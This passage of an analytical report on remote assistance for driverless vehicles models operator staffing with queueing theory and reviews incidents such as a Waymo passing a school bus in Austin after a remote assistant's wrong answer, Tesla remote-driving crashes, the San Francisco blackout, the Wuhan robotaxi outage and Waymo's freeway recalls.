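| 50 | 71% | 0.5% | 3 seconds |
| 65 | 93% | 44% | 12 seconds |
| 69 | 99% | 86% | 1 minute |
| 75 | 107% | Nearly all | Grows until demand falls |

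At 75 requests a minute, the queue grows by five vehicles a minute. After 28 minutes, 140 vehicles are waiting, and a new arrival will wait two minutes. After an hour, 300 are waiting, and a new arrival will wait more than four minutes. If demand then falls back to 50 a minute, the team needs 15 minutes to clear the backlog.

This calculation exaggerates the problem for a fleet of limited size, because a vehicle that is already waiting sends no new requests. If each of 1,500 vehicles requests help after an average of 20 minutes of driving, the fleet produces 75 requests a minute when all are driving. Demand falls as vehicles start to wait, and it matches the team's capacity of 70 requests a minute when about 1,400 vehicles are still driving. Of the other 100, 70 are receiving help and about 30 are waiting. Delays then settle at around half a minute, although random variation will sometimes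 make them longer.

Erlang C also assumes that people work equally fast at any workload, and it ignores mistakes. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. In the example, the team passes that point at 50 requests a minute, when waits are still negligible. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo, who studied several operators sharing a group of robots, also found evidence in a simulation that operators may be more effective below their maximum capacity. A company that staffs only to keep waits short may therefore be losing accuracy, which waiting times don't measure.

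Outsiders can't apply these formulas with much confidence, because no company publishes its request rate. Goodall assumed that vehicles would request help as often as Waymo's test vehicles disengaged in California in 2018, once every 397 hours, and that each request would take five minutes. He calculated that 19,072 remote operators working in shifts could support all driving in the United States. *Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2019) also relied on disengagements, which for Waymo occurred once every 11,154 miles. At that rate, Waymo's current 4 million miles a week would produce about one request every 28 minutes, and the company would have little reason to keep 70 people on duty. Disengagements are evidently a poor substitute for help requests, and both staffing estimates are probably much too low. The paper's broader conclusion, that remote support needs far fewer people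 than a safety driver in every car, is better supported, because Waymo already operates that way.

### Requests that arrive together

Requests are correlated when one event causes many of them. A power cut that turns off traffic lights, as in San Francisco in December 2025, can cause the same problem for every vehicle in the area. A faulty map or software update can do so across several cities.

Such events barely change the averages. Suppose that the fleet in the example normally sends 50 requests a minute, but that once a day all 1,500 vehicles on the road ask for help at the same moment. The day's average rises only to about 51 requests a minute, and average utilisation to 73%, but the last vehicle waits more than 20 minutes for an operator. If the requests are also harder than usual and take three minutes each, it waits about an hour.

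*Reverse to Advance* (Qiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar warning about robot arms that practise tasks such as placing a disk on a rod. A second program undoes each attempt so that the arm can try again, and a person tidies up only when the program fails. In one test-tube task, the person worked for 42 seconds during 1,365 seconds of robot activity. The researchers multiplied such measurements by ten to estimate that one operator assisting ten robots at once would be busy for 8.5% to 30.8% of the time, depending on the task.

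The fan-out formula would give limits of about 33 robots for the test tubes and 119 for the disks from the same measurements. Qiao and colleagues caution that their averages do not bound the number of simultaneous alerts or the waiting times. They measured one robot at a time, so their figures don't show whether ten robots would fail together. They suggest staggering the robots' schedules to reduce clashes, but did not test this. Staggering would do little if, for example, a change in the lighting caused every arm in the room to fail.

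Goodall describes an extreme case in which a government stops all driverless vehicles in a city during an emergency. About 147,000 vehicles are moving in Boston at an average moment, nearly eight for each of the 19,072 operators who could support the whole country on an ordinary day. Even if all those operators were on duty and free to help Boston, some vehicles would wait more than half an hour.

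Smaller clusters of requests also matter. Daw and colleagues modelled a system in which a vehicle that is unsure what lies ahead sends many simulated versions of the next few moments to different people at once, so that an answer is ready for whichever one occurs. Each request therefore creates a batch of tasks. The researchers also mention closely spaced groups of vehicles as a source of batches, and the same mathematics can describe ten taxis that reach the same blocked street.

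If there were always enough operators, and batches of n tasks arrived at rate λ, the average number of operators at work would be nλ/μ and the variance n(n + 1)λ / (2μ). Single requests arriving at rate nλ would give the same average, but the variance for batches is (n + 1)/2 times as large. In the example, 50 independent requests a minute occupy 50 operators on average, with a standard deviation of about 7. If the requests come in groups of ten, the average is still 50, but the standard deviation is nearly 17. The 20 spare operators on a team of 70 cover almost three standard deviations when requests are independent, but little more than one when they come in tens. Covering as many standard deviations with groups of ten would take a team of about 97. Daw and colleagues conclude that a company will always have too few staff if it treats batches as a higher rate of single requests.

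### Pooling and triage

Combining the teams that serve different cities reduces the staff needed to handle ordinary variation, because a busy minute in one city often coincides with a quiet one elsewhere. Suppose the 50 requests a minute in the example come equally from five cities. For fewer than 0.5% of requests to wait, five separate teams would need 20 people each, or 100 in total, while one combined team would need 70. Daw and colleagues find the same effect in their estimates for whole metropolitan areas. Drivers in Los Angeles cover 2.1 times as many miles as those in Minneapolis, but supporting them would take only 1.8 times as many remote staff.

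Pooling also helps in a local emergency. If 300 vehicles in one city asked for help at once, a local team of 20 would take about 15 minutes to reach the last of them, while the pooled team of 70 would take about four. Vehicles in the other cities would wait behind that backlog unless the company gave them priority or reserved some operators for them. Pooling doesn't help when a problem such as a software fault affects all the cities at once, or when the emergency damages the mobile network, because spare operators then cannot reach the vehicles.

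Triage, or answering the most urgent requests first, can reduce the harm a queue causes. A taxi blocking a fire station should come before one waiting in a car park. But if all requests take equally long, changing their order leaves the average wait the same, and every vehicle moved forward delays others. The company must also know which requests are urgent. A vehicle that cannot interpret the scene may not recognise that it is blocking a fire engine, and an operator who checks each request before ranking it uses time the team is short of. Daw and colleagues left different classes of request, and operators with different skills, for later research.

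When many vehicles need the same information, a company could save time by sending it to all of them at once. One message that a road is closed might replace hundreds of separate exchanges, but any mistake in the message would also reach every vehicle.

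## Incidents in which the remote person made the error

Queueing models estimate how long a vehicle waits for an answer and assume the answer is right. In a few publicly recorded cases, a remote assistant gave a wrong answer or a remote driver hit something. The best documented case of a wrong answer occurred in Austin, Texas, on the morning of 12 January 2026. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published a preliminary account of it in March.

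### A school bus in Austin

A school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street had stopped in the right-hand lane to pick up pupils. Its red lights were flashing, and two stop arms, which are hinged stop signs, were extended from its left side. Texas law requires drivers approaching a bus with these signals to stop and remain stopped.

The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an empty Waymo that approached a school bus from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three cars then passed the bus. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After another car passed, an assistant in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo then drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, and the car behind it did the same. None of the six vehicles that passed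 the bus hit anyone.

The weather was clear and it was daylight, so poor conditions don't explain the answer. The NTSB has not published what the assistant saw or how long they looked, so the explanations that follow are guesses. The question may have confused the assistant, because it asked both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were on, and "No" could answer either part. The passing cars may also have briefly hidden the stop arms, or the assistant may have pressed the wrong button.

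Some news reports differ from the official account. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) says the Waymo was behind the bus, but it was in the oncoming lanes. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) says the passing cars prompted the Waymo to ask for remote assistance, whereas the NTSB's page gives only the order of events. If The Star is right, human drivers illegally passing the bus made the software less confident in its correct decision to stop.

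The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. It was still investigating in November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months, so 2027 at the earliest. The NTSB can only recommend changes, and Koopman notes that NHTSA has failed to respond satisfactorily to many of the NTSB's earlier recommendations on automated vehicles.

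The assistant worked in Michigan, which is relevant to Senator Markey's concern about overseas staff. Network delay could hardly have mattered, because both the bus and the Waymo were standing still. The incident shows that assistants employed in the United States can still get a basic American traffic rule wrong, though one mistake doesn't show that assistants in the Philippines are equally accurate.

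### Why the vehicle accepted the answer

In Austin, the ADS followed dangerous advice, although the companies had given assurances that their systems would ignore it. The vehicle should have waited because of what some lights and a sign meant, but the assistant had just told the software that there was no such reason to wait. Another car drove through right afterwards, so the lane ahead was probably clear and a check for obstacles would have found nothing wrong.

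To reject the "No", the ADS would have needed to give enough weight to its own evidence that the signals were on. It presumably had some, because it had already stopped. The weight it should give that evidence after a person disagrees depends partly on probability.

Suppose the software put the chance of active signals at 80%, and assistants answer this kind of question correctly 99% of the time. These figures are invented. The two ways of hearing "No" are then:

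- The signals are on and the assistant is wrong: 0.80 × 0.01 = 0.008
- The signals are off and the assistant is right: 0.20 × 0.99 = 0.198

The chance that the signals are on, given the "No", is 0.008 / (0.008 + 0.198), or about 4%. Software that acts on the likelier possibility would therefore drive on, even though it had assigned a high probability to the signals being on before it asked. That initial probability would have to be above 99% for the software not to drive on after a "No".

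A rule that also weighs the consequences could give a different result. If passing a loading school bus is a hundred times worse than waiting unnecessarily, a 4% chance that the bus is loading is easily enough to justify waiting. The company could also require a second assistant to confirm any answer that contradicts the software. In the example, a second "No" from an equally reliable person would reduce the chance to about 0.04% if the two people made mistakes independently, but they might well make the same mistake if they were looking at the same obstructed view.

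Waiting would have done very little harm in Austin. The bus would eventually have folded in its stop arms and driven away, and the Waymo could then have continued without anyone's help. The Waymo was already behaving correctly when it requested remote assistance, and the answer made its behaviour worse.

### The software defect that came first

Waymo had recalled its software a month earlier for a different failure involving school buses. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA on 10 December, describes vehicles that stopped or slowed for a bus and then moved off by themselves too soon.

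The fault arose from the interaction of two features. Waymo had designed its vehicles not to obstruct "priority vehicles", a category that includes school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 then changed how the ADS predicted other road users' intentions. After the change, the ADS sometimes determined that it was blocking the bus and should drive on to clear the road. The first event that Waymo traced to the fault occurred on 22 September. Police or school authorities issued 12 related citations between 25 September and 14 November.

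Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo installed a correction on all 3,067 affected vehicles so that the automated driving system would no longer prioritize getting out of the way over remaining stopped for a bus. The formal recall came after this repair. Waymo reported no collisions.

The Austin school district had documented 19 violations by Waymo vehicles. The district said that five of them happened in November, after Waymo reported updating its software (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). It asked Waymo to keep its vehicles off the road while pupils were travelling to and from school. On 24 November, NHTSA emailed Waymo to ask whether it would comply (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Waymo refused, according to Koopman. Waymo believed that its vehicles now did better around school buses than human drivers, but Koopman's rough calculation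 put their record at perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers.

The January incident happened after the update, but the fault that the update corrected does not explain it. The ADS stopped, sent a query, and moved only after a remote person answered that there were no active signals. The update makes the software give priority to an active school bus, so it has no effect when the software is operating on the answer that no signals are active.

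The recall report mentions "other enhancements" to behaviour around school buses but does not describe them. If one of these made vehicles more likely to request remote assistance when they detected a bus, the update may have replaced some software errors with human ones. No public source confirms this, but it would be a natural change for engineers to make.

NHTSA is now examining whether the update was adequate. On 6 November 2026 it opened a "recall query" into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the incidents it had identified took place after the company finished installing the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The query does not establish that the update failed. NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential, Bot Mutiny reports, and has not said how many of the later ones involved a remote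 assistant. That number would show whether mistakes like the one in Austin are rare or part of a pattern. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, although schools were closed for part of that time.

### Tesla's crashes under remote driving

Tesla's remote staff can steer and brake, so they make different kinds of mistakes. NHTSA's Standing General Order requires companies to report crashes that involve automated vehicles. Tesla at first withheld its crash descriptions as confidential, then released them in May 2026. They showed that people had been driving remotely in two of the crashes. A third case appeared in the data published in July, and *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its 'Robotaxis,' data shows* (Lambert, 2026) reports two more from the September release.

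| Date and place | What happened | Speed | Did Tesla mark the operator as remote? |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Austin | The car mounted a kerb and hit a metal fence | 8 mph | No |
| January 2026, Austin | The car hit a temporary barricade at a construction site | 9 mph | No |
| May 2026, Houston | The car hit a tree stump while leaving a dead-end road | 2 mph | Yes |
| August 2026, Dallas | The car touched a parked SUV while squeezing past a concrete mixer | 0.4 mph | Yes |
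| August 2026, Austin | The car hit a dumpster in an alley | About 1 mph | Yes |

The last three are in NHTSA's data under report numbers 13781-15395, 13781-16678 and 13781-16679. Tesla reported only property damage in each of them.

In most of these cases, the remote person took over a car that had stopped or could not proceed by itself. Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, an analysis of the same data, finds that four of the five descriptions mention this. In the first, the ADS would not move forward, and an employee riding in the car as a safety monitor asked for support. The remote operator accelerated, turned left and drove into the fence. The January crash also followed a monitor's request, for help with navigation, according to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows*. The monitor in each car presumably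 had a better view than the remote operator, but did not prevent the crash.

Network delay could have contributed to the two faster crashes, in which a lag of 300 milliseconds would have made obstacles look about a metre farther away. In Dallas, the same lag would have made a difference of only 5 centimetres, so a misjudged gap seems the more likely cause. Cameras may show a narrow space from an unhelpful angle, and a remote driver can't lean out of the window to check. The Houston crash is harder to judge because Tesla described the stump as hidden in a grassy slope. A driver in the car might also have missed it, but could have got out and looked.

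Tesla described the person in the Houston crash as a "remote assistance operator" but entered a remote driver in the driver-type field. Searching the descriptions for remote driving could miss this crash, while searching only the driver-type field would miss the first two. According to Motorhead, Tesla also reported its automated system as "verified engaged" in all five crashes. It is therefore unclear whether the software was unable to brake for an obstacle while the remote person was driving, or was able to but did not brake in time.

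### A wrong fact and a poor view

The Austin assistant gave a wrong fact to a system that could otherwise drive competently, while Tesla's operators had to drive with a limited view. Remote driving errors led to more collisions in these records, but giving the system a wrong fact could do more harm.

Tesla limits remote driving to 10 mph, which keeps the force of an impact low, and the operator usually learns of a mistake at once because the car touches something. A vehicle that drives itself after a remote assistant gives it a wrong answer has no such limit. The speed limit on East Oltorf Street is 35 mph, and the Waymo could have continued driving normally. The assistant may have returned to the common pool and begun another request without learning that the answer was wrong.

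Waymo argues in its recall report that the sensors remained fully able to detect people while its vehicles passed stopped buses. This is an advantage over a remote driver watching a screen, and it may be why nobody was hurt. But the law makes drivers wait because a child can step out from behind the bus too late for anyone to brake. Claims Journal reports that in one of the earlier Austin incidents, a Waymo stopped briefly and then set off while a pupil was crossing the street.

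The two kinds of error also need different precautions. A lower maximum speed, more cameras or automatic braking might have prevented several of the Tesla crashes, and sending someone to the car would remove the problem of the remote view. None of these would correct a false statement about a school bus. Clearer questions might help, and so might a rule that the vehicle stays where it is until its sensor data match the person's answer or someone else confirms it. That rule would make some vehicles wait longer and would work badly for a vehicle blocking a fire engine.

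Aurora has made remote steering impossible, which prevents crashes like Tesla's, but remote staff can still give its trucks wrong information. Motorhead found no crashes under remote driving in more than 2,700 reports that Waymo and Zoox had filed since 2021. This is expected, since both companies say their staff do not drive remotely, and it does not show how good the staff's advice is.

### Errors without a total

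Lambert observes that every remote takeover in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision, but companies file these reports only after crashes. Tesla does not disclose how often its operators take control. Five crashes in 50 takeovers would be an alarming record, while five in 5,000 would mean that 99.9% ended without a reported crash. The five crashes do show that remote driving can fail even at walking pace. They are also a noticeable share of the 43 Tesla robotaxi crashes that Motorhead counts since July 2025, given that operators probably drive only a tiny part of the distance.

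The missing total is a bigger problem for remote advice. Suppose one in ten of Waymo's 400,000 weekly rides included one question that an assistant answered. If assistants were right 99.9% of the time, they would still give 40 wrong answers a week. Most would probably cause only a delay or an odd route, and the public would never hear of them. One well-documented mistake is therefore consistent with 99.9% accuracy, but also with much higher or lower accuracy.

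Investigators learned what happened in Austin largely because the bus carried cameras. Koopman points out that most of the school bus reports come from Austin for the same reason, while those from Atlanta depend on someone happening to see a violation. The January incident would not appear in NHTSA's crash data because there was no collision. The published citation counts also differ. Waymo's recall report gives 12, while NHTSA's summary for the new query lists eight from the Austin district, according to Bot Mutiny. Bot Mutiny could not explain why that figure was so far below the district's 19 violations.

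Correct answers are even harder to find in public records. If an assistant correctly tells a vehicle that a bus has active signals, the vehicle waits and no one files a report. Waymo already scores its assistants on correctness, so it should be able to publish an error rate. It would need a separate rate for each type of question, because assistants might be almost perfect at judging whether a cabin is empty and much less reliable with school buses, and an overall average would hide the difference.

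### After the collision in Santa Monica

Eleven days after the Austin incident, another Waymo was in a more serious incident near a school, but this time the remote person's involvement was useful. A 9-year-old girl got out of a car in a queue of traffic in Santa Monica, California, and hurried across the road between two stationary vehicles. The Waymo, which was empty and travelling at 17 mph, braked but hit her. She had minor injuries and did not need an ambulance to hospital, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026).

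The preliminary account mentions no remote advice before the collision, and any advice probably could not have arrived in time. The vehicle had to prevent the collision on its own, and investigators have not yet determined whether it should have been going more slowly beside a school.

After the collision in Santa Monica, an assistant in Novi called the emergency services and later directed the vehicle to the kerb, where it remained until the police arrived. The girl had already walked to the east kerb, the side on which a northbound vehicle would normally pull over, so it was important to know where she was before moving the vehicle. In San Francisco in 2023, a Cruise robotaxi had moved after a collision and dragged an injured pedestrian. The NTSB doesn't report whether the assistant in Novi checked where the girl was, or how soon they learned of the collision.

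## Incidents in which help was not requested or did not arrive

In Austin, a vehicle requested help and received a wrong answer. Remote assistance can also fail when nobody answers in time or the vehicle never requests help. In San Francisco in December 2025, vehicles waited too long for answers. In several incidents in 2026, vehicles drove into closed lanes or continued through floodwater, and no public account mentions a request for help.

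### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. The California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxis as a passenger service, asked Waymo why its vehicles had stopped in lanes and junctions. Waymo (2026) replied in a filing on 30 January.

Waymo's vehicles treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Sometimes a vehicle also asks a remote assistant to confirm that it may cross, and waits for the reply. Between noon and 11 PM, 829 Waymo vehicles spent time in the blackout area. They had no notable difficulty for the first few hours, but at about 5 PM confirmation requests rose well above their usual level and replies took longer than usual. Some vehicles waited at dark junctions and added to the congestion. At about 5:55 PM Waymo suspended its service and hurried to park its vehicles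 or return them to the depot. It resumed service the next day, except where the power was still out.

Waymo does not explain why the surge came at 5 PM, even though some lights had been out since noon. The sun set just before five that day, and an unlit traffic light may be harder to recognise in the dark. Traffic had also had hours to build up. Whatever the reason for the timing, the requests had a common cause, which is the hard case for a shared team in queueing models. A vehicle that got an answer at one junction with unlit lights could also have to request help again at another a few blocks later.

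The commission counts a "stoppage event" whenever a vehicle stands for 120 seconds or more and cannot proceed without outside assistance. Waymo logged 1,593 in the affected area, nearly two for every vehicle that passed through. At two minutes or more each, they total more than 53 hours. Over 96% ended with the vehicle driving on by itself. In the remaining cases, at most 63, staff or others had to retrieve the vehicle, though some of these vehicles had parked out of the way of traffic.

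Waymo cautions that dark signals did not cause all these stops. The count may include vehicles held up by congestion, erratic drivers or a stationary car in front. Waymo adds that, without an expert review of each stop, it is not always certain that the vehicle needed the assistant's help to proceed. This is a fair objection to using 1,593 as a measure of blocked junctions, but Waymo offered no better number. The commission had also asked how long the stoppages lasted, and Waymo gave the times of the surge and the suspension but no durations. Its figures therefore don't show how long the vehicles were in the way, although the 96% shows that they were still able to drive.

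The effect on emergency services is similarly unclear. Waymo knew of two vehicles that emergency crews had switched out of autonomous mode and moved by hand, but declined to speculate about the crews' wider experience.

Waymo said that software now alerts its staff when requests about dead traffic lights suddenly increase, so that they can act sooner than on 20 December, when about 55 minutes passed between the surge and the suspension. It said staff can also mark a region as having a blackout, which accounts for the dark lights, so the vehicles send fewer requests about them.

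The second change probably matters more. Waymo had added the confirmation as a precaution for a manoeuvre that its vehicles could usually manage, and when replies slowed down, vehicles stood in junctions waiting for them. Marking the region replaces many separate answers with one. However, a person then checks fewer junctions, and some of the unchecked ones may need it, for example where a police officer has begun to direct traffic.

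### The Wuhan outage

On the evening of 31 March 2026, driverless taxis from Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service, stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan, China. The police began receiving reports at 8:57 PM, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026), and the authorities and Apollo Go staff went to the scene. In a briefing early the next morning, the police reported no injuries and attributed the stoppage to a suspected system failure.

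*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) cites media reports of at least 100 vehicles, while the police mentioned only "several". It also describes videos of other cars running into the back of stationary taxis.

"System failure" could refer to the software in the cars, Baidu's servers or the network between them. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that so many simultaneous stops were more likely caused by a breakdown in communication with the central system than by the driving software. An automated message in one of the cars gave a "network issue" as the cause, which fits this explanation. But Zhu was reasoning from outside the company, and an automated message does not establish the cause. Baidu had not commented publicly when Wang's article appeared. The police's provisional wording is the only official explanation in these accounts,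 so the cause is best treated as unknown.

A taxi carrying one passenger, Lu Guanggu, stopped on an elevated section of the city's Third Ring Road. He called customer service repeatedly, but nobody answered. The automated message came after about 30 minutes. He could open the doors but stayed inside because heavy traffic was passing close by. The journey should have taken about 20 minutes but took nearly two hours.

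If Zhu is right, hiring more remote staff would not have solved Baidu's problem, because they could not have connected to the cars. Baidu's ability to drive its vehicles remotely would not have helped either. But Lu's taxi left the main carriageway after the in-car SOS system responded, so some connection to it must have been working by then. For at least part of his wait, the problem may have been too few staff.

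Chinese regulators suspended new autonomous vehicle licences across mainland China in response to the outage, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses*. Apollo Go's existing service in Wuhan had already resumed when Wang contacted the company.

### Vehicles that drove on

The vehicles in San Francisco stopped when uncertain, but four of Waymo's recalls in 2026 concern vehicles that kept moving when they should have stopped, remained stopped or stayed out of an area.

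| Recall | Vehicles covered | Events reported | What the vehicles did | What Waymo changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flooded roads (26E026) | 3,791 | One, on 20 April | Detected the water, slowed and carried on | Limits on where and when vehicles drive, from the same day |
| Freeway construction zones (26E035) | 3,871 | 13, from 11 April to 18 May | Passed closure signs or drove between cones | New software, from 16 to 29 June |
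| Closed freeway lanes (26E086) | 4,488 | 11, from 1 October to 9 November | Entered closed lanes | No final remedy by late November; vehicles kept off freeways |
| Manually directed traffic | 4,488 | A collision | Went wrong after losing sight of the officer giving directions | New software, complete by 6 November |

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) contains Waymo's account of the flood. An empty vehicle came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. The software detected that the water might be too deep to cross, but the vehicle continued at a lower speed. Waymo describes the defect as a tendency to "slow but not stop" for such water on faster roads. The error was therefore in how the software responded to the water it had detected. As an interim measure, Waymo has limited driving in places and weather with a high risk of flooding. When NHTSA acknowledged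 the recall, it told Waymo to file an amended report describing the final remedy.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo lists two groups of events covered by the construction-zone recall. In Phoenix, once on 11 April and five times on 19 April, vehicles drove past signs closing freeway ramps and into construction zones that the authorities had planned in advance. On 18 May, seven vehicles in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane and entered lanes with active construction.

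Waymo attributes the Bay Area events to the software failing to recognise the construction zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. The second cause resembles the school bus fault of 2025, in which the software prioritised getting out of the bus's way over staying stopped. Software that ranks two dangers in the wrong order may still assign high confidence to its choice, in which case uncertainty would not trigger a request for human help.

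Waymo's remedy included better recognition of construction zones, a lower speed when the vehicle detects that it may be in one, and a better response to emergency vehicles there. Waymo also made operational changes that "enable more Remote Assistance capability" once a vehicle has entered a freeway construction zone, but it doesn't say what the extra capability is or how the remote assistant learns that the vehicle is there. A person could be very useful in helping the vehicle find a way out among workers and machinery. But this help begins after the vehicle has made the dangerous mistake of entering, when it may already have passed the first workers at speed.

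### The freeway ban in California

The problem continued after the June update. California's DMV barred Waymo from running driverless vehicles on the state's freeways from 11 November, for testing as well as for rides. It called the operations an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). The DMV cited two incidents. On 5 November, three Waymo vehicles entered a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass California Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. The ban will last until Waymo gives the DMV enough evidence that its vehicles detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. Waymo then paused freeway rides in all its other markets.

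In the I-280 incident, the Waymo tried to drive past a "traffic break", briefly using the shoulder, until the police blocked its way. In a traffic break, patrol cars weave slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can overtake. This makes a gap in the traffic while someone clears debris or a crash. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls being confused by a first traffic break but slowing down and staying behind the patrol car.

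Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the filing on closed lanes lists eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November, Waymo updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", but three more vehicles then entered lanes coned off for construction. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the filing dates these three entries to 9 November. The DMV places three vehicles on US 101 on 5 November. If both dates are right, these were separate groups, and the second entered closed lanes three days after the update and two days before the ban.

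The other November recall followed a collision at a junction where an officer was directing traffic. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the vehicle was following the officer's directions until something temporarily hid the officer from view. A human driver would usually remember the signal and wait. The vehicle may have treated the instruction as expired once it could not see the officer, though the published accounts don't describe its reasoning.

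These events are few compared with Waymo's half a million or more rides a week, and the company reported no collisions or injuries in the closed-lane incidents. But as with remote operators' mistakes, nobody outside Waymo can calculate a failure rate, because the company does not publish the number of correct responses.

### Why nobody was asked

Neither Waymo's reports on the flood and the construction zones nor the press accounts of the two November filings mention a help request before the vehicles drove on. This is only weak evidence that the vehicles did not request help, because the recall form has no field for remote assistance, and it was the NTSB that disclosed the remote assistant's role in Austin. Waymo's vehicles can also send a request while moving, so one of them might have requested help and continued before anyone answered.

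An answer would have been of little use to a vehicle that kept going. At 65 mph it would cover about 145 metres in the five seconds an assistant took to recognise a closed lane, so the answer would often describe cones it had already passed. For help to prevent such an entry, the software must detect a problem early and classify it as serious enough to slow down or stop for. In the flood, it apparently detected the problem early but did not classify it as serious enough.

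This limits what remote staff can contribute. If a vehicle requests help in 60 of every 100 situations in which it is about to do something dangerous, a team that always answered at once and never made a mistake could prevent at most 60. Hiring more people or shortening the delay would not prevent the other 40. Senator Markey's questions about licences, latency and location, and the proposed California limit of three vehicles per person, all concern the quality of the answers.

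Waymo could make its vehicles request help more readily, and better methods for estimating a system's uncertainty might help determine when they should. But vehicles in San Francisco requested help too often with a manoeuvre they could mostly handle, and the requests delayed one another. A lower threshold for requesting help on freeways would catch some closed lanes, but it would also produce requests about many harmless cones, and the vehicle would have to slow down in fast traffic while it waited for each answer.

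Information can also come from outside the vehicle. Waymo's changes after the May incidents help it identify planned construction zones, and a company can warn a vehicle about those whether or not the vehicle's software registers any uncertainty. A map of planned closures won't include a traffic break that the police have just begun. The officers are best placed to notice the problem then, but an officer weaving across a freeway can hardly use the telephone line or voice link that California now requires.

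### The argument against stopping

A system that may not notice its own mistakes can be made to stop at the slightest doubt, but *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is not always safe. A minimal risk condition makes a vehicle less likely to hit something because the vehicle moves less or not at all. However, this reasoning depends on everyone else being able to adapt to a stationary vehicle, which an ambulance behind it on a narrow street may not be able to do.

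In Austin in 2026, after a shooting in which three people died and 14 went to hospital, a driverless vehicle reportedly stalled in the road and obstructed an emergency medical vehicle on its way to the scene. The driverless vehicle hit nobody, so a safety record based on collisions would not include the incident. In 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped together in San Francisco's North Beach district and blocked its narrow streets. In 2024, driverless vehicles that had stopped in Austin because of severe weather partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp.

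Tandon and colleagues want vehicles to recognise people with authority over the road, understand their gestures and spoken instructions, and accept guidance from remote staff. They point out that a firefighter who wants to override a vehicle's decision must currently go through remote assistance or move the vehicle by hand. Emergency crews often have only seconds to decide, so the extra step can cause harm.

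The cases show that stopping can be dangerous, but not how often it is. Tandon and colleagues collected them from news reports, hearings, a court case and a city agency, all of which are more likely to record a stop that caused trouble than one that prevented a crash. At least four of the 11 entries in their table of "stopping incidents" also involve a vehicle that moved when it should have stayed still, including one that drove away from police officers and one that drove through emergency scenes and into fallen wires. Another appears to be the Cruise crash of 2023. These four entries support the wider complaint that vehicles misread people and emergencies, but not the narrower one that they stop too readily.

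The November recalls support the same conclusion. Highway workers would have been safer if the vehicles had stopped before the cones. How a vehicle should behave while it waits for an answer depends on how much harm waiting could do, and to whom. Waiting beside a loading school bus does almost no harm and may save a child. At a junction where the traffic lights are out and other cars are queued behind, the vehicle could wait for a limited time and then cross as it would at a four-way stop, which Waymo already designs its vehicles to do. In a live freeway lane, neither waiting nor continuing may be acceptable, and the vehicle needs to leave the lane before it requests help.

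Tandon and colleagues recommend remote guidance, which would help with many of their cases. It would have helped less in San Francisco's blackout, when remote assistance itself ran short, and perhaps not at all in Wuhan.

### Changing the whole fleet

Waymo has mostly responded to these incidents by changing every vehicle at once, whereas a person on call helps one vehicle at a time. The flood restrictions covered 3,791 vehicles on the day of the incident. Hogan expects the social side of driving, such as understanding what a police officer wants, to improve in the same way, "recall by recall".

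The dates in the filings partly support this argument. The seven Bay Area vehicles entered the construction lanes on 18 May. An internal safety committee restricted freeway driving the next day to keep vehicles away from the danger, but the software repair took about six weeks. Waymo began installing the new software on 16 June and finished on 29 June. According to Waymo's filing, freeway operations began to resume on 25 June, but Popa dates the return of public freeway rides to late July. The company may have driven without passengers first.

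The repair also failed to last. Vehicles entered closed lanes again from October, and again three days after the November update. NHTSA is asking whether the 2025 school bus update worked. An update can correct the pattern engineers found in past incidents, but the next closure may have different signs or unexpected gaps between its cones. An update can also spread a new fault to every vehicle, as the August 2025 software release did with the handling of school buses.

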